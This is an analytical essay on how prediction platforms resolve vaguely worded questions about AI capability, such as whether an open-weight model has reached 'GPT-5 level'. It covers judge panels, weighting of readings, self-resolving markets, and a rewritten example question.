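Suppose five independent judges are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

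10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 94%.

The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four judges are right. Now suppose that half the time all five follow the same signal, such as one widely shared article, and that this signal is also right 80% of the time. On those occasions the panel is no better than a single judge, so its accuracy falls to

0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 80% = 87%.

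Adding judges hardly helps, because when the shared signal is wrong, it misleads all of them at once. Even an unlimited number of judges would be right only 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90% of the time.

In this example, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. Kota measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the three language models. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three should have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. Some of this correlation arose because Kota gave all three models the same search results, so one missing article could mislead them all. The same can happen to a council whose members read the same briefing.

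Kota also tested letting each model see the others' arguments before giving its final answer, and accuracy was only 76%. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers, but the thesis's own counts don't support that explanation. After reading the arguments, the models changed just 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of seven percentage points, so the models must have been doing worse before the discussion began, perhaps because their prompts were different. The experiment gives little evidence that discussion either helps or harms accuracy.

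Human judges also have reasons to make the same mistakes. According to the crypto news site The Defiant, a Wall Street Journal investigation in May 2026 found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of UMA's votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. AI experts seldom have such a direct interest, but they read the same launch posts and leaderboards. Those who followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra may all have seen the same misleading comparison of its ARC-AGI-3 score with an older model's.

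Adding judges makes the majority verdict less accurate when a signal misleads most of the panel. If each of five independent judges has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. This can easily happen when the criteria contain a technicality that most people overlook, in which case one careful reader of the rules may be a better judge than twenty distinguished researchers.

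### When there is no correct answer to find

Condorcet's calculation requires a question with a correct answer. The S&P 500 question had one, regardless of how the models answered. Whether o3-mini had reached "GPT-4.5 level" depends on how much each skill counts, because o3-mini was better at science and mathematics and GPT-4.5 was better in many languages. Two judges who knew every score could still disagree if one cared more about mathematics and the other about languages, and neither would have made a mistake that another judge's vote could correct. Until someone decides how much each skill counts, neither judge can be described as "right 80% of the time."

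A larger panel would still give a steadier verdict, but it would measure how people in the pool use the term. With more votes, a Yes becomes increasingly certain if most of the pool are mathematicians, and a No does if most are translators. A platform could define the correct answer as whatever most of a named pool would say, and Condorcet's formula would then apply again, with each judge's vote as evidence of the pool's opinion. The result would be a reliable measure of that opinion, but how well it measured the model's ability would depend on who was in the pool.

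Agreement on a definition doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose three judges accept that a model is at GPT-5 level only if it matches GPT-5 in programming, science and languages, and that they assess it as follows:

| | Programming | Science | Languages | GPT-5 level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
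| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In each subject, a majority of the three judges finds that the model matches GPT-5, so by the agreed definition it has reached the level. But each judge thinks it falls short in a different subject, so all three conclude that it hasn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The verdict depends on whether the panel votes on each subject or on the final answer, and a rule that calls only for "a majority of experts" doesn't specify which vote to use.

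These problems matter less when the gap between the models is wide, as it was between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-3. The question then has a clear answer, and a panel can help catch a misread table or a contaminated score. Traders most need a reliable verdict when a model is near the threshold, but a panel helps least there because the answer depends on how the judges weigh the evidence.

A platform could measure how often this happens by giving its closed capability questions to a second panel that hadn't seen the original verdicts. None of the studies above did so. The sample would need many close cases, because panels with different standards would still agree on clear ones such as GPT-3. It would also need to be fairly large. If the panels agreed on 45 of 50 questions, the true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

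High agreement between the panels would not show that their verdicts are correct, because both might have relied on the same benchmarks. To test this, the platform could ask people to compare the two models on work they actually need done, without knowing which model is which, and check whether the panels' verdicts predicted which one they chose.

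## Reading and writing forecasts with vague terms

Suppose a platform asks whether an open-weight model will reach GPT-5 level by a certain date, but doesn't define the level. The judge might require a model to match GPT-5 on one well-known benchmark, on most of the benchmarks in some list, or on all of them. To get a good score, a forecaster has to estimate how likely a model is to meet each standard and how likely the judge is to apply it.

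### Three readings of one question

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model satisfies reading i, and wᵢ the chance that the judge adopts that reading. The probability of a Yes is then

P(Yes) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

With some invented numbers, this gives:

| Reading of "GPT-5 level" | Chance that a model satisfies it | Chance that the judge adopts it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches GPT-5 on at least one benchmark | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
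| Matches it on most of them | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Matches it on all of them | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | | 100% | 69.5% |

A forecaster with these beliefs should report 69.5%, which is a good forecast of the verdict, even though she doesn't give any of the three events a 69.5% chance. Someone who wants to know whether open models will match GPT-5 across the board needs her 20% estimate, which they can't work out from the published number.

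The forecast can also change when nothing has changed in AI. If the judge posts a comment that makes the strictest reading the most likely, swapping the first and last weights, the forecast falls to 47%. Gen's market on whether a rival had surpassed OpenAI received eleven clarifications in about five weeks, and each could have changed the forecast in this way.

The formula assumes that the judge picks a reading without regard to how the models perform. A judge who sees the results first may lean towards whichever reading fits her overall impression. In that case, each pᵢ must be the chance that a model satisfies the reading given that the judge adopts it, which is harder to estimate.

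Now suppose the platform annuls the question whenever the readings disagree. A model that matches GPT-5 on every benchmark also satisfies the two looser readings, so all three give Yes with a probability of 20%. All three give No only if no model satisfies even the loosest, which has a probability of 5%. The platform therefore scores the question 25% of the time, and the chance of a Yes when it does is

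0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%.

Since an annulled question doesn't affect her score, the forecaster should now report 80%. If the chance of matching GPT-5 on at least one benchmark rises from 95% to 99%, her forecast should rise to 0.20 ÷ 0.21, or 95%, even though the chance of matching it on all of them hasn't changed.

A third arrangement is to split the payout. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* explains that a Polymarket contract can have a final value of "unknown", which pays each side half. If a contract did this whenever the readings gave different answers, a Yes share would be worth 20% plus half of 75%, or 57.5%. The same beliefs about AI can therefore produce forecasts of 57.5%, 69.5% or 80%, depending only on how the platform handles the vague term.

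In all three cases, the number still lies between the probability under the strictest reading and the probability under the loosest. A reader who trusts the forecasters can therefore treat it as an upper limit on the probability under the strictest reading and a lower limit on the probability under the loosest.

Market prices have the same problem. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that where token holders settle disputes, a price includes a forecast of their decision as well as of the event, and casual observers can't separate the two. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and voters would wrongly settle one in ten No outcomes as Yes. A contract that pays $1 on Yes is then worth 60% + 40% × 10%, or 64 cents, before traders allow for the risk of holding it. Traders are right to include the voters' errors because a wrong answer from the oracle changes who gets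 paid, as *The Oracle Is Not Enough* points out. Nechepurenko doesn't measure the effect and limits the argument to token votes, but the same calculation applies to any judge whose reading is uncertain, including a Manifold creator or a council of professors.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way for a question writer to rule out some interpretations of "GPT-5 level" is to specify a dated version of GPT-5. OpenAI will eventually shut that version down, so the writer should save its relevant scores when the question opens.

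Specifying the harness removes another source of doubt, but a harness chosen today may understate what a later model can do, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. The question writer therefore has to decide whether to ask about the models themselves or about what customers can get done with them.

The checklist Metaculus moderators use to approve questions includes looking for fallback sources, which help when a benchmark's owner stops updating it. A replacement benchmark needs its own threshold, and the question writer has to specify when to switch to it. For example, the condition "if the index is discontinued" doesn't cover an index that continues but doesn't include GPT-5.

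Mahrous and Di Pietro checked Polymarket contracts for phrases about postponements, ties, unavailable sources and similar contingencies. Contracts with at least one such phrase had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those contracts, the ones that covered contingencies more fully had much lower odds. They attribute the higher odds to writers adding these clauses when they expect trouble, not to the clauses themselves. The data can't prove this, but they suggest that a writer who foresees one problem should keep looking for others.

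With a panel that has named members and a voting rule, "GPT-5 level" still has several possible readings, but their weights are easier to estimate. Running the panel takes money and time, and forecasters spend some of their effort studying the judges. Having the members announce their reading when the question opens would help at little expense. If they keep to it, that reading has a weight of 1, and forecasters only have to predict AI progress, not how the panel will interpret the term.

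The writer could instead ask three questions, one for each reading. Forecasters would answer 95%, 60% and 20%, and readers could use the answer they care about. Readers could also spot mistakes, because a strict reading can't be more probable than a looser one. But if 24 people each spend half an hour a week on a question, two more questions take another 24 hours a week, and each question may attract fewer forecasters. The writer also has to repeat the full criteria in each question. Metaculus discourages linking to another question for its terms, because forecasters then miss details they should read.

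Fractional resolution keeps a single question but publishes the weights. In the example, Yes could pay 50% if a model satisfies only the loosest reading, 80% if it satisfies the first two, and 100% if it satisfies all three. The expected payout is

35% × 0.5 + 40% × 0.8 + 20% × 1 = 69.5%.

This number is the same as before and no easier to interpret, but traders no longer gamble on the judge's choice, and the final value records how far the models got. The drawback is that the weights are arbitrary and someone has to defend them. On Polymarket, only 0.4% of the 802,863 markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro examined ended in an even split, a void or some other indecisive result.

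### Paying forecasters for agreement

All of these repairs still require someone to find out the answer. A self-resolving market avoids this by paying forecasters according to a later forecast. In the crudest version, the market pays out at its own closing price, so anyone with enough money can push the price in their favour, and nobody has a reliable reason to push it back.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. It builds on peer prediction, a family of methods from the mid-2000s that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The market works as follows:

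1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast serves as the answer. The organiser uses it to pay everyone except the last few forecasters, who get a flat fee.

A forecaster earns money for improving on the person before her. If the previous forecast was q₀, hers is q and the last one is r, her score is

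r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. She scores +0.17 if the last forecaster says 80%, and −0.17 if the last forecaster says 40%. In a version with tradable contracts, a Yes share would pay 80 cents in the first case and 40 cents in the second, which is a form of fractional resolution.

Paying forecasters to agree with just any peer would encourage them to lie. A forecaster whose peer can see her report has a reason to exaggerate, because two confident forecasts that roughly agree earn more than two hesitant ones that match exactly. If the peer can't see it, she has a reason to move her forecast towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both incentives fade when the peer she is paid to match has seen enough further evidence. The last forecast then stands in for the truth, and reporting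 honestly is her best strategy as long as she expects the others to be honest.

How much evidence is enough depends on how informative each forecaster is. Let δ measure, from 0 to 1, how well a forecaster's evidence distinguishes a true Yes from a true No, and suppose that no piece of evidence has less than a 10% chance of turning up in either case. If k more people contribute before the market ends, a false report can open a gap of at most

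2.22 × (1 − δ)ᵏ

between what a forecaster believes and what she expects the last person to say. To keep this gap below one percentage point, the market needs 16 more people if δ is 0.3, but 52 if δ is 0.1. Metaculus' question about a Chinese model's MMLU score drew 64 forecasters. In the second case, 52 of them would have received the flat fee, leaving only 12 whose pay depended on what they predicted. These are worst-case limits, so a smaller number might do in practice.

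The mathematics also requires that all forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. These conditions may not hold for questions about AI. The second fails, for example, if most forecasters read the same launch post.

Suppose the forecast for a capability question stands at 85% because of a misleading benchmark comparison. One forecaster notices that the two scores come from different harnesses and reports 30%. In the theory, later forecasters recognise that she knows something and adjust. If they ignore her and the last one reports 90%, her score is −0.78, a large penalty even though she was right. An ordinary market would have paid her once the outcome was known.

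The design offers some protection against empty agreement, because forecasters who all repeat the same number don't improve on one another and so earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that other odd outcomes are possible, such as everyone swapping the meanings of Yes and No, but consider them less plausible. A complete swap does seem unlikely. Forecasters seem much more likely to all take "GPT-5 level" to mean a high score on one famous test, and the market would then pay them for agreeing on that meaning, whatever the asker had in mind.

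The organiser can limit the damage by placing trusted people at the end, which the paper allows. A platform could give those places to a resolution council, whose members would see everyone's forecasts before giving their own. The average of their answers would be less erratic than one person's answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tests a related method, which divides forecasters with good track records into two teams and pays each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. In a randomised test on questions with checkable answers, these forecasters were as accurate as a group scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third that had no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, expert forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, effects that nobody can check directly.

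Karger and colleagues also describe how it can fail. In their example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all do serious research and say 500 million. They could also all do a quick search and say 100 million, or do nothing and say zero, and no one would gain by changing her answer alone. The bad outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the research, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

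Bias is a separate problem, because a forecaster who thinks the other team is too optimistic has an incentive to copy its optimism. The paper proposes recruiting people known to be well calibrated, so that forecasters gain nothing by assuming the other team is biased. This works less well for a vague term, because a forecaster can have an excellent record on elections and epidemics and still have her own idea of what "GPT-5 level" means.

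A laboratory experiment in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* also found that people can trade in very similar ways whether a market settles on its own prices or on the real outcome. This is encouraging, but it is only one case study. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the evidence on such mechanisms as limited and mixed, and call testing their own mechanism the most important next step. For now, these methods, which don't settle what a question means, look most promising for clear questions that nobody can check, such as the effect of a policy.

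### Is more precision always better?

The example of the Kalshi debt market comes from a LessWrong discussion that began with a post by a financial trader who was annoyed by a Manifold market. Users had bet on how much of a certain day in 2022 would pass before someone used a "big red button" to take down LessWrong's front page. The page went down within hours, but the administrators found that a bug had let an unauthorised user press the button, and the market's creator decided that this didn't count. Anyone who had seen the page go down and bet accordingly stood to lose. The creator later cancelled the market and everyone got their play money back.

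The post argues that if a market leaves this much open, people trade on what they know about the person resolving it, and the price is no longer informative about the world. One of its examples is a market on whether Russia would use chemical weapons in Ukraine. The author thinks hedge funds would research the creator's political sympathies if serious money were involved.

Several commenters accepted this but thought it overlooked the time that long criteria take to write and read. If Manifold required what Metaculus requires, many people wouldn't bother to ask their questions, and a vague forecast may be better than none. Others thought detail could make things worse, as it had in the debt market. One commenter tried to fix the button market by requiring the page to stay down for the rest of the day. That would have made the criteria clearer, but a trader who had only seen that the site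 was down would still have lost.

An engineer at Manifold largely agreed with the post, saying that subjective resolution is good for bets between friends but bad for questions with a larger audience. This distinction seems sensible, because someone who reads a probability in a newspaper can't ask the people behind it what they meant, as friends can.

Mahrous and Di Pietro's data are also relevant to whether precision puts people off. They gave each Polymarket contract one point each for a named source, a date and a number, and subtracted from the score for phrases such as "significant" or "credible reporting". At least $1,000 was traded on 83.0% of the contracts that scored three, compared with 50.5% of those that scored zero. Contracts with longer descriptions had less trading. Traders may therefore prefer rules that are precise but short, although a contract's subject mattered far more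 than its wording. The data don't show how many questions people gave up on writing, which was the commenters' main worry.

David Manheim, in *systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, looks for a middle way by comparing forecasting with accounting. American accounting relies on many detailed rules, which are predictable but encourage people to look for loopholes. International accounting relies more on general principles, such as giving an accurate picture of a company's finances, and on accountants' judgment in applying them. Manheim thinks forecasters naturally prefer detailed rules because they want to know what they will be scored on. People who read forecasts want the answer to fit the question's purpose.

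He would still keep rules. When someone challenged him in the comments, he said that a question's intent should decide between interpretations only when the wording is ambiguous. He also wants writers to think about intent before they choose the wording. For instance, "Will Democrats pass H.R.2280 and receive 51 votes in the Senate?" is clear, but it resolves No if Congress puts the same gun-control measure into a different bill. He would rather ask about "a bill such as H.R.2280" that limits straw purchases of firearms, where one person buys a gun for another, and accept some doubt about what qualifies.

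His critic replied that people disagree about whether wording is clear, and that flexible resolution is hard to make work beyond a small group of like-minded people. The critic had become less comfortable with Polymarket after the criteria in its market on a US election appeared to change.

Manheim's test is worth adopting for capability questions because it adds only a sentence or two. If the market about GPT-4's MMLU score had opened with a statement of its purpose, traders would have known that contaminated scores didn't count. But a statement of purpose can't replace a missing number. Gen explained at some length what "strongly" was for, and traders still didn't know how large a lead it required.

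### A rewritten question

"Will there be an open-weight GPT-5-level model by June 30, 2026?" leaves open which GPT-5 it means, what counts as open, and how to measure the level. A full version, as someone might have written it in January 2026, could look like this:

*Will an open-weight model match the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by June 30, 2026?*

Purpose: to find out how soon after GPT-5's release a developer offers a general-purpose model of about the same ability for anyone to download.

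1. "GPT-5" means the version OpenAI labels "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The mini, nano and Pro models and later versions such as GPT-5.1 are not the reference.
2. A qualifying model is a single general-purpose model whose developer has made the weights available for anyone to download by 11:59 p.m. UTC on June 30, 2026. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code. Leaked weights don't count.
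3. On August 31, 2026, the judges save a copy of the index from Epoch AI's website. The question resolves Yes if any qualifying model's score is equal to or higher than GPT-5's in that copy, whatever the margins of error, and otherwise No. A model without a score doesn't count.
4. If Epoch AI has not updated the index since June 30, or the index no longer includes GPT-5, the judges choose the qualifying model they consider strongest. They then take every benchmark on which one independent organisation has run both models with the same harness and number of attempts, each at its highest reasoning setting. The question resolves Yes if the chosen model equals or beats GPT-5 on more than half of these benchmarks, and otherwise No.
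5. If there are fewer than five such benchmarks, each judge gives a probability that the chosen model is at least as capable as GPT-5, and the question resolves to the median.
6. The judges are three people named here, with a named substitute. They decide by majority vote, publish their reasons and don't forecast on the question. If the wording is unclear, they choose the reading that best fits the purpose. If it is clear, they follow it.

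The title names the index because Metaculus advises against headlines that overstate the criteria, as "GPT-5 level" would. The checklist also recommends removing any complicating detail that doesn't make a question more insightful. A platform that can't resolve questions to a percentage could annul the question instead of applying the fifth rule.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends using examples to make instructions concrete. For this question, one example would be that a model that beats GPT-5 but trails GPT-5.2 is enough for a Yes. In hindsight, Kimi K2.6 is a real example. It was 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5 in Epoch's mid-2026 table, so the question would have resolved Yes if the model kept that lead until the end of August.

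The third rule uses scores from the same day because Epoch's recalculations can move a model past GPT-5, as happened with GLM-5.1. Such a narrow result still isn't meaningful, but everyone knows in advance which table will settle the question.

One foreseeable problem is that Epoch stops publishing the index in July. The fourth rule then applies, and the judges have to look for tests that both models have taken. If they find seven and the open model wins four, the answer is Yes. The result would depend partly on which tests had already been run on both models. The judges could ask someone to run the missing ones, since OpenAI didn't plan to shut down this version of GPT-5 until December 2026. For a question that ran until 2028, they would have only GPT-5's old scores, so its writer would do better to list the benchmarks and those scores at the start.

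The other surprise is a model that a developer has tuned for the tests in the index. It scores 151, but people who use it for their work find it clearly worse than GPT-5. The question still resolves Yes, because the third rule is clear and the judges therefore don't consider the question's purpose. An exception for "overfitted" models would let the judges reach the answer the asker wanted, but traders would then have to guess how much tuning the judges would tolerate, so the question would again depend on a vague term.

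A second question could handle this better by asking whether a qualifying model will win at least half of a set of blind comparisons with GPT-5, on tasks that people bring from their own work. The comparisons would cost money, and someone would have to run them before the shutdown. But the gap between the two forecasts would be informative. If the index question stood at 90% and the blind comparison at 60%, forecasters would be giving at least a 30% chance that a model reaches GPT-5's score but fails the blind test.
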